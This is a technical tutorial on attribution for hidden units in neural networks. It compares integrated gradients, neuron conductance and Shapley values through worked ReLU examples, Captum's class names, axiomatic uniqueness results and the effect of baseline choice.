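# Agreement between Shapley values, integrated gradients and neuron conductance for hidden units in a classifier

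## Hidden units, attributions and three questions about them

Attribution methods divide a neural network's output among the things that produced it and give each share a number. Researchers use them to find out which pixels led an image classifier to choose a class, or which intermediate numbers inside a network mattered to a particular answer. Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, average what an input adds to the output over every order in which the inputs can be added. Integrated gradients accumulate the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Neuron conductance is the part of integrated gradients that flows through one chosen unit inside the network. Researchers apply all three inside networks, but they use them there to divide different quantities, so the results can differ without any disagreement between the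 methods.

### A classifier and its insides

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces one number per class. In a feed-forward network, the computation runs in one direction, layer by layer. A hidden unit, also called a neuron, computes a single number between the input and the output. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input.

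The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. The softmax then converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Most work on hidden units uses the logits. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), which introduced conductance, used the top class's logit for its image experiments. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) did the same to avoid saturation. Once one class is far ahead, its probability stays near 1 and hardly moves, even when the hidden units' activations change.

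The derivative of a class score with respect to an input measures sensitivity. If the derivative is 5, raising that input by 0.01 with everything else fixed raises the score by about 0.05. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, one per input. It is popular because one or a few passes through the network give the whole list, whereas changing the inputs one at a time takes at least as many runs as there are inputs (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). However, a derivative describes only small changes. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative, so a switched-off unit shows no sensitivity to a small change, even if a larger change would switch it on.

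Dividing an output into shares also requires a baseline to measure the output against, which is a reference input that stands for "absent". In *Captum*, the paper on an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) leave the choice of baseline to the user and warn that it needs care. For images, they mention black, white, or the average of the two as common choices. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a zero embedding vector for text. Many attribution methods, including integrated gradients, satisfy completeness, meaning that the shares add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.

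### Three questions about one unit

Someone who studies a hidden unit may want to know which inputs drive it, how much it matters to the class score, or which inputs affect the class score by way of it. The answers are, in that order, the *input attribution* of the unit, its *importance*, and the *attribution through* it. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to pull them apart:

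u = max(0, 3a + b)

v = max(0, a)

class score = 10v − 2u

At the input a = b = 1, the activations are u = 4 and v = 1, and the score is 10 − 8 = 2. At the baseline a = b = 0, all three are zero. Both sums stay positive between the baseline and the input, so the ReLUs change nothing, the network behaves linearly over that range, and the shares are unambiguous.

| Quantity | What gets divided | Among what | Shares |
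|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution of u | activation of u, 4 | inputs | a: 3, b: 1 |
| Importance of the units | class score, 2 | hidden units | u: −8, v: 10 |
| Attribution through u | u's share of the class score, −8 | inputs | a: −6, b: −2 |

Input a is the main reason u is active. Because u counts against the class, a's effect through u is −6. Input a also feeds v and contributes 10 through it, so its total contribution to the class score is 4. Reading a heat map of the inputs that drive u as a map of the evidence for the class would give the wrong sign for the effects of both a and b through u.

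Activation and influence also differ in real networks. A ReLU activation is never negative, but Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the unit's influence on the prediction can have either sign. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, its projective field is its effect on the output, and its contribution combines the two. They computed contributions for the image classifier ResNet-50 over 50,000 validation images. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (sets of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image) than activations were, so a lot of the activity contributed little to the class score under study.

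Leino, Sen and colleagues tested this more directly in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). They took VGG16, another image classifier, and tried to build a detector for a single class by keeping some units of one layer and setting the others to zero. They ranked the units either by average activation or by influence, meaning the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit, averaged over images of that class. For the class "chainsaw", the full network found 14% of the images, the best detector built from activations found 21%, and the best one built from influence found 71%, all with no false positives. Detectors built from influence also did better on the other four classes reported. They could match the full network with as few as 1% of the units, while those built from activations needed at least half. Five classes in one network is a small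 sample, but the wide gap is evidence against treating a strongly active unit as an important one.

Knowing what activates a unit also doesn't tell us how the unit affects the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ADAG*, a system that automatically describes groups of neurons in language models. It computes two lists for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The input attribution multiplies each input token's value by the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to that value. The output contribution multiplies the activation by the derivative of each output logit with respect to the neuron. They report that neurons with similar input attributions often push the output in opposite directions. When they joined the two lists end to end and sorted the neurons into 16 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, 14.4% of the pairs within the same group had output contributions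 of wholly opposite sign. Their own method reduced this to 0.1%. That reduction is less surprising, because their similarity score is zero whenever two neurons' input attributions or output contributions point in opposing directions. The 14.4% is more informative because it shows how often a fairly natural way of grouping neurons mixes opposite effects.

### Same question, same output, same baseline

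Two attribution methods are comparable only when both are used to answer the same question about the same output. Zhang and colleagues separate feature attribution, which distributes a model's output over its inputs, from component attribution, which distributes that output over internal parts such as neurons. The input attribution of a unit explains the unit's activation instead of the model's output, so it doesn't involve a class.

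Even with the question fixed, "the output" can be defined in several ways. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean contribution across all classes, because a unit that raises every class score equally has no effect on the probabilities. Melander and colleagues use only the top logit. Arora and colleagues select neurons by their effect on the sum of the top five logits. Leino and colleagues call this choice the quantity of interest and show that changing it can change which units are most influential, without making either result wrong. On a photograph of a sports car, the two units with the most influence on the "sports car" output picked out a wheel and the side of the car. When they changed the quantity to the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, the most influential unit in the same layer picked out the hard top.

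Their procedure also combines two of the questions by first finding the units that matter to the class and then finding the pixels that drive those units. In the small network above, this means finding that u has importance −8 and then reporting 3 for a and 1 for b. Both steps are sound, but the final pixel values are shares of a unit's activation, not of the class score, so they should not be checked against conductance.

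Baselines need the same care, and for hidden units there is more than one convention. Ablating a unit means setting it to its baseline value and measuring the change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues use the unit's activation on the reference input as the baseline, while Captum's ablation class for layers uses zero unless the user supplies another value. The two differ for a unit such as max(0, a + 0.5). If a is zero on the reference input, the unit's activation there is 0.5, and ablating the unit to zero removes that 0.5 as well.

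### Which tool computes what

The Captum library covers all three questions, but its class names don't make clear which class answers which question. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the methods into three groups. Primary attribution attributes the model's output to its inputs, layer attribution attributes the model's output to the neurons of a layer, and neuron attribution attributes one neuron's activation to the inputs. PyTorch's tutorial is less clear. It introduces neuron attribution as the analogue of layer attribution for a single neuron, so a reader might expect it to return one entry from the layer's list. For a 32 × 32 colour image and a layer of 12 channels of the same size, layer attribution returns 12,288 numbers, one per unit, and neuron attribution returns 3,072, one per input value.

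Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page includes NeuronConductance, which belongs in a different group because it attributes the class score to the inputs through the unit. Like the other methods there, it returns one number per input, but it also takes a target class. It needs one because, at each step between baseline and input, the Captum source code multiplies the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit by the derivative of the unit with respect to each input. The shape of the result and the presence of a target class are enough to place every attribution class in the table.

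| Quantity | Captum classes | One number per | Target class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution of a unit | NeuronIntegratedGradients, NeuronGradient, NeuronGradientShap, NeuronDeepLift, NeuronFeatureAblation | input | no |
| Importance of units | LayerConductance, LayerIntegratedGradients, InternalInfluence, LayerGradientXActivation, LayerFeatureAblation | hidden unit | yes |
| Attribution through a unit | NeuronConductance | input | yes |

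Some classes listed in the same row don't produce shares that add up. NeuronGradient returns bare derivatives, and InternalInfluence averages derivatives without multiplying by the change in activation, so both measure sensitivity. Captum's *Layer Attribution* page also lists LayerActivation, which returns the activations and attributes nothing. LayerConductance and LayerIntegratedGradients both divide the class score among the units, but they follow different routes from the baseline activations to the actual ones, so any disagreement between their results reflects a real difference in method.

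The most confusing name is "Neuron Integrated Gradients", which two groups use for different methods. Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients divides a unit's activation among the inputs by running ordinary integrated gradients with the unit's gradient in place of the class score's. Shrikumar and colleagues use the name for a faster way of computing total conductance, which divides the class score among the hidden units. For the small network above, Captum's class returns input attributions of 3 and 1 for the unit u, while the method of Shrikumar and colleagues returns −8 for u and 10 for v. Captum provides total conductance through LayerConductance, whose documentation links to their paper.

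Captum's descriptions list KernelSHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, only under primary attribution. Using it on a hidden unit takes a small wrapper function, and the choice of function determines which question is answered. If the function maps the network's inputs to the unit's activation, KernelSHAP attributes that activation to the inputs. If it maps a hidden layer's activations to the class score, KernelSHAP estimates the importance of each unit in that layer to the score.

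### A unit with three inputs

The small network above is linear between its baseline and its input, so it cannot separate one method from another. A single unit with a negative weight can:

h = max(0, x₁ − 1.2x₂ + x₃)

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). At the input the weighted sum is 1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.8, so the activation is 0.8; at the baseline it is 0. The task is to divide this activation of 0.8, rather than a class score, among x₁, x₂ and x₃. x₂ is the difficult input, because setting it to 1 while the other two are 0 lowers the weighted sum to −1.2, and the ReLU still returns 0, as it did at the baseline.

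## Gradients and integrated gradients of a hidden unit

Before dividing the activation of 0.8, it helps to know how the activation responds to a small change in each input. Write the unit as h = g(z), where z = w·x + b. Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, b is the bias, and g is the nonlinear function. The chain rule gives the derivative of the activation with respect to input i:

∂h/∂xᵢ = wᵢ × g′(z)

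At the input (1, 1, 1), z is 0.8, so the ReLU's slope is 1 and the three derivatives are 1, −1.2 and 1. At (1, 1, 0), z is −0.2, so all three derivatives are 0. For a unit deeper in the network, one backward pass starting at the unit gives its derivative with respect to each input.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is different from contribution. For example, the unit u = max(0, 3a + b) from the earlier network has an activation of 2.3 at a = 0.1 and b = 2. Its derivatives are 3 for a and 1 for b, so it is three times as sensitive to a as to b, but b contributes 2 of the 2.3.

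Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying each derivative by the input's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it gives 0.3 to a and 2 to b, which add up to the activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares it to how people find what drove a linear model's prediction, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature.

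The analogy fails when the function bends between the baseline and the input. Suppose the output is min(1, 2x), the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. The output goes from 0 to 1 and only x changed, so x should get all of the credit. But the output stops rising at x = 0.5, so the derivative at x = 1 is 0, and so is its product with the change in x. Both measures therefore give x no credit. This problem is called saturation, and ReLU networks can easily produce it, since min(1, 2x) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x). Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example, although their paper has max where it should have min.

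Gradient times input can also overshoot. The function max(0, x − 1) has the value 0.1 at x = 1.1. Its derivative there is 1, so gradient times input gives x a credit of 1.1, eleven times the output. (Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate overshooting with the same function at an input just below 1, but the derivative is 0 there and the product is correct. The input has to be just above 1.)

Gradient times input can satisfy completeness even when the function is nonlinear, so Sarpong and Commey (2026) make too strong a claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* when they write that it does so only for linear functions. The three-input unit is nonlinear, but its products of gradient and input are 1, −1.2 and 1, which add up to 0.8, as completeness requires. Completeness also holds for any ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies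 every activation by that number and leaves the same ReLUs on, so the network is linear along the line from the baseline to the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) replace the derivative at the input with its average along that line. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the share of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The point inside the derivative is the baseline at t = 0 and the input at t = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method for a network's output, but F can be any number computed from the inputs, including a hidden unit's activation. Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, published in 1974 for dividing a joint cost among the people whose demands cause it.

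For min(1, 2x), the derivative is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 1, so x gets the full credit of 1. For max(0, x − 1) at x = 1.1, the derivative is 1 over the last eleventh of the line and 0 before that, so x gets a credit of 0.1.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

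With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so the sum reduces to gradient times input. For min(1, 2x), one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8, 25 steps give 0.96 and 101 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of inputs, since each gradient calculation covers all of them.

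Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Let φ(t) be the value of F at the point x′ + t(x − x′). As t increases, each input changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

φ′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IGᵢ, so the IGᵢ add up to the change in F.

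ReLUs have a kink at zero, where the derivative doesn't exist. Crossing a kink at isolated points is harmless, because single points don't affect an integral, but IG can be undefined when the whole line runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal all along the line, so the derivatives don't exist anywhere on it, and IG is undefined. Software will still return an answer, but the answer depends on how the network computes the maximum. If the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, all the credit goes to x₂ when the network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ when it computes max(0, x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

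### The closed form for one unit

For a single unit that receives the inputs directly, the integral has an exact solution. The derivative with respect to input i is wᵢ g′(z), and z moves at a constant rate from its baseline value z′ to its final value z. The average of g′ over that interval is the change in g divided by the change in z. Hence

IGᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

If z and z′ are equal, the ratio becomes g′(z) and the shares add up to zero. Otherwise, each input's share is its contribution to the change in the weighted sum, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every input. The nonlinearity therefore scales all the shares together without changing their proportions.

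In the three-input unit, z and the activation both go from 0 to 0.8. The ratio of the change in activation to the change in z is 1, so IG and gradient times input both give (1, −1.2, 1). With a bias of −0.4, z goes from −0.4 to 0.4 while the activation goes from 0 to 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5. IG now gives (0.5, −0.6, 0.5), which adds up to the 0.4 change in activation. Gradient times input still gives (1, −1.2, 1), which adds up to 0.8, twice the change.

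Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the sum of the shares with the change in output and to add integration steps if they differ. This is a strong test for a single unit because the common factor gives every share the same relative error. If z has changed and the total is right, every share is right. The test is weaker for deeper units, where errors in different inputs can cancel.

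The closed form also exposes two weaknesses. At the input (1, 1, 0), the original unit without the bias has a weighted sum of −0.2. Its activation is 0 at both ends of the line, and IG assigns zero to every input. But x₁ alone would have raised the activation to 1, and x₂ prevented this. The straight line changes both inputs at once and never passes through a point where the unit is on, so IG doesn't capture their opposing effects.

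The other weakness is instability. With x₁ and x₃ kept at 1, raising x₂ to 1.66 gives a weighted sum of 0.008, so the unit is barely on and the shares are (1, −1.992, 1). At x₂ = 1.67 the weighted sum is −0.004, and all three shares are 0. The activation fell by only 0.008, but the share of x₁ fell from 1 to 0. This happens because the baseline sits on the ReLU's kink, so the unit is on for either the whole line from baseline to input or none of it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that ReLU and max functions can make IG oversensitive to the input in this way. They also prove a limit on how fast the shares can change when the function's gradient changes smoothly.

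DeepLIFT, another attribution method, uses the same ratio of changes at each nonlinearity and combines the ratios layer by layer. It therefore matches IG for one unit but only approximates it across several layers, because average slopes don't obey the chain rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the approximation is usually good but fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

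Sundararajan and colleagues show the cost of this shortcut with two networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1, and IG gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, so its attributions depend on how the network computes the function.

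### The axioms and the 2017 claim

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they didn't trust experiments to settle which method is right. When an attribution does badly on a test, the fault may lie with the method, with the model, or with the unnatural inputs that the test creates, and they could not think of an experiment that separates the three. They therefore asked which properties any reasonable method should have. The five that matter here are:

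| Axiom | Requirement | Why IG satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′). | The proof above |
| Linearity | The shares for αF + βG are α times the shares for F plus β times the shares for G. | Derivatives and integrals are linear. |
| Dummy | An input that never affects F gets zero. | Its derivative is zero everywhere. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same shares. | Derivatives depend only on the function. |
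| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes F, and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal shares. | The two inputs stay equal along the whole straight line. |

In the three-input unit, symmetry applies to x₁ and x₃, which both get 1.

Other methods besides IG also satisfy the first four axioms. IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but each possible route gives a *path method*, which credits input i with the changes in F that come from moving input i along the route. The same proof of completeness works for every path method because the total depends only on the endpoints, but the individual shares depend on the route. If the three-input unit's inputs change one at a time, in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, the activation stays at 0 until the last step, and the shares are (0, 0, 0.8) instead of (1, −1.2, 1).

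Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. If both claims hold, the straight line would be the only choice for anyone who accepts these axioms and wants a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, can also satisfy all five axioms.

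### Why the claim failed

For the first claim, the 2017 paper relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing instead of giving its own proof. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Friedman assumes that cost functions are smooth, start at zero and never decrease as demand rises, and that every share is zero or positive. Under these conditions, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is an average of monotone path methods, whose paths move each input in only one direction. Neural networks can have outputs that decrease as an input rises, and inputs with negative shares. Even in the three-input unit, the activation can fall when x₂ rises, and the share of x₂ is −1.2.

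The gap matters because the conclusion is false, as Lundstrom and colleagues show with a counterexample. They use F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0).

1. Raising x₂ while x₁ is 0 changes nothing.
2. Raising x₁ while x₂ is 1 raises F from 0 to 1, so x₁ gets 1.
3. Lowering x₂ while x₁ is 1 returns F to 0, so x₂ gets −1.

The shares are (1, −1). They add up to the total change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. However, every monotone path between these two points keeps x₂ at 0 and gives (0, 0), so no average of monotone paths can produce (1, −1). The result is also strange, because x₂ gets a share of −1 even though its value is the same at the baseline and the input.

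The counterexample refutes the 2017 claim only if "path method" means a method that uses monotone paths, because the detour is not monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues read the claim this way because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths. If any path is allowed, the counterexample doesn't refute the claim, but Friedman's theorem doesn't prove it either. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the four axioms force a method to be an average over paths of any kind.

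They fix this by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*: if F never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no input may get a negative share. This rules out the detour, since x₁x₂ never decreases as its inputs rise from 0 to 1. With the axiom added, they prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. In the central step, they add a linear function steep enough that the total never decreases, apply Friedman's theorem to the total, and then use linearity to subtract the added part. That argument needs smooth functions, but they extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along kinks.

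The second claim had a separate gap, which Lerma and Lucas point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). The symmetry axiom applies only when inputs have equal starting values and equal final values. A method can therefore follow the straight line whenever the axiom applies, take another route otherwise, and still satisfy the axiom.

### What does single out integrated gradients

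Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with *affine scale invariance*, the requirement that a change of units leaves the shares alone. A model that takes a temperature in Celsius should give the same shares as the equivalent model in Fahrenheit. This forces the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, so a method can no longer switch routes. Symmetry then settles the shape. Suppose the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows (t, t²), so that x₂ lags behind x₁. For the symmetric function x₁x₂, this path gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which violates the axiom. Only the straight line keeps all the inputs level. This is the first of four sets of axioms that they prove leave IG as the only method:

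| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity) |
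| All methods with a baseline, applied to analytic functions (those equal to their Taylor series near every point) | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the derivative of F with respect to input i nowhere exceeds the derivative of G with respect to input j, then i gets no more credit per unit of change in F than j gets in G. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. With a zero baseline, for example, x₁ gets two thirds of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets one third. Continuity extends the rule from polynomials to the functions they approximate.

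Proportionality is the most useful of these axioms for a hidden unit. When F depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, it requires each input's share to be proportional to that input's value. The inputs of the three-input unit can be rescaled to 1, −1.2 and 1, so that the activation depends only on their sum. Proportionality then makes the shares a multiple of (1, −1.2, 1), and completeness fixes the multiple at 1. So anyone who accepts proportionality, completeness and invariance to rescaling has to accept IG's answer for this unit.

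Whether to accept proportionality is less clear. It comes from cost sharing, where every investor's dollar is worth the same, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more sensible there than in machine learning. A single unit is a favourable case because its activation depends only on a sum. However, raising x₂ alone from the zero baseline does not change the activation, which gives anyone who thinks this should count a reason to reject −1.2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

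### Changing the baseline

All of these results take the baseline as given. For the three-input unit at (1, 1, 1), the closed form shows what other baselines do:

| Baseline | Activation at baseline | Change to divide | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

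With the baseline (1, 0, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so its attribution is zero. The attributions now sum to −0.2, the difference between the unit's activation and what it would be with x₁ alone. Neither this answer nor the original one is wrong, because they measure changes from different baselines. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where IG gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

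The baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) lies halfway along the line from the original baseline to the input, and using it halves every share for this unit. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the shares over many baselines on such a line and proves that this average equals a single integral along the whole line, with a weight that rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input.

Integrated gradients always gives zero attribution to an input that equals its baseline value, so it can miss inputs that matter to the classifier. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, the input is a photograph of a blackbird and the baseline is a black image. The bird's black pixels get zero attribution, even if the classifier uses them to recognise the bird.

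Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. They ask for both because an input with a near-zero output can still carry signal. For example, someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that image were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

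A near-zero output is an even weaker guide for a hidden unit, because a ReLU outputs exactly zero over a large region of inputs. The baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give an activation of 0, so the attributions sum to 0.8 in either case. But with (0, 1, 0), the weighted sum starts at −1.2 and the unit stays off for the first 60% of the line. The ReLU's average slope along the line is therefore 0.4, and x₁ gets 0.4 instead of the 1 it gets with (0, 0, 0).

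## Shapley values, with inputs or hidden units as players

Integrated gradients move all the inputs away from the baseline together, whereas the Shapley method switches them on one at a time. An input's effect then depends on which others are already on, so the method averages that effect over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns by working together. In a neural network, the players can be inputs or hidden units, and the payoff can be an activation, a class score or the accuracy of the whole network.

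### Orders and coalitions

A coalition is a set of players that are present while all the others are absent. Its value v(S) is the payoff when exactly the players in S are present. For the three-input unit h = max(0, x₁ − 1.2x₂ + x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), the payoff is the activation, and an absent input takes its baseline value of 0. Three inputs form eight coalitions:

| Inputs present | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
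|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1 | −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Activation, v(S) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

When player i joins a coalition S, its marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is the average of this difference over all the orders in which the players can join, with S containing whoever joined before i. Here there are six orders:

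| Order of joining | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.767** | **−0.733** | **0.767** |

In the first row, x₁ raises the activation from 0 to 1, x₂ lowers it back to 0, and x₃ raises it to 0.8.

A marginal contribution depends on who joined earlier but not on their sequence, so orders with the same earlier players can be grouped. For n players, this gives the formula

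φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i. With three players, it is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both other players, and 1/6 if S contains one of them. For x₂ the formula gives 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−1.2) = −0.733, as in the table.

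Integrated gradients gave (1, −1.2, 1) for the same unit and baseline. The Shapley value of x₂ is closer to zero because x₂ has its full effect of −1.2 only when both other inputs are already on. If it joins second, it can remove only the existing activation of 1, and if it joins first, it has no effect because the activation is already zero.

Averaging over orders also avoids the two weaknesses of integrated gradients on this unit. At (1, 1, 0), where every integrated gradients share is zero, the Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5, 0). When x₂ rises from 1.66 to 1.67, with the other inputs at 1, the integrated gradients share of x₁ falls from 1 to 0, but its Shapley value falls only from 0.503 to 0.5. The Shapley value doesn't jump because it is a weighted sum of a fixed number of activations, each of which changes continuously with the inputs.

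Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra player. Ten inputs have 1,024 coalitions and thirty have over a billion, so larger problems need sampling.

### The axioms

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list the four axioms that single out the Shapley value. Efficiency is completeness under another name, and linearity carries over unchanged from functions to payoffs. The other two are the dummy and symmetry axioms, restated for coalitions:

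- **Null player:** a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players get equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives a short proof that no other method satisfies all four. The proof starts with an all-or-nothing payoff, which is 1 if every member of some group R is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside R never change this payoff, so they get zero. The members of R are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1 divided by the size of R. Any payoff is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing payoffs, so linearity determines the shares for every other payoff.

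The weight on a group is the part of the payoff that its members produce together, beyond what the smaller groups within it account for. For a group of two or more, this weight is the members' interaction. In the three-input unit, x₁ and x₃ each have a weight of 1 on their own. The pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} each have −1, because x₂ cancels what the other input adds alone. All three inputs together have 0.8, and the remaining groups have 0. Splitting each weight equally among the group's members again gives x₂ a value of −1/2 − 1/2 + 0.8/3 = −0.733.

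The null player axiom doesn't work in reverse. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a player with a Shapley value of zero may still matter, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, if the output is |x₁ − x₂|, evaluated at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, whichever input joins first raises the output to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Both inputs therefore have a Shapley value of 0, even though the output depends on both.

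### What "absent" means

The uniqueness theorem starts from a complete list of coalition values. It doesn't say how to obtain them, and a network can't run with an input missing. Somebody has to choose what replaces the missing number, and each choice leads to different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless. Sarpong and Commey call it often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution. There are three common definitions:

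| Definition of absence | Value of a coalition S |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | the output with the inputs in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline |
| Background average | the average output with the inputs in S at their actual values and the rest copied from examples in a data set |
| Conditioning | the average output over only those examples that match the actual input on S |

The last two differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose the data for the three-input unit contain only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), equally often. The average activation is then 0.4, so at (1, 1, 1) both methods divide 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4:

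| Definition of absence | Amount to divide | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.767 | −0.733 | 0.767 |
| Background average | 0.4 | 0.383 | −0.367 | 0.383 |
| Conditioning | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Averaging over the background examples halves the original values, because half of the examples match the zero baseline and the other half match the input itself, which gives values of zero. Conditioning makes the value of x₂ positive even though its weight is negative. In these data, x₂ = 1 only when the other two inputs are also 1, so x₂ = 1 implies that the activation is 0.8. The other two inputs are equally informative, so all three get equal credit.

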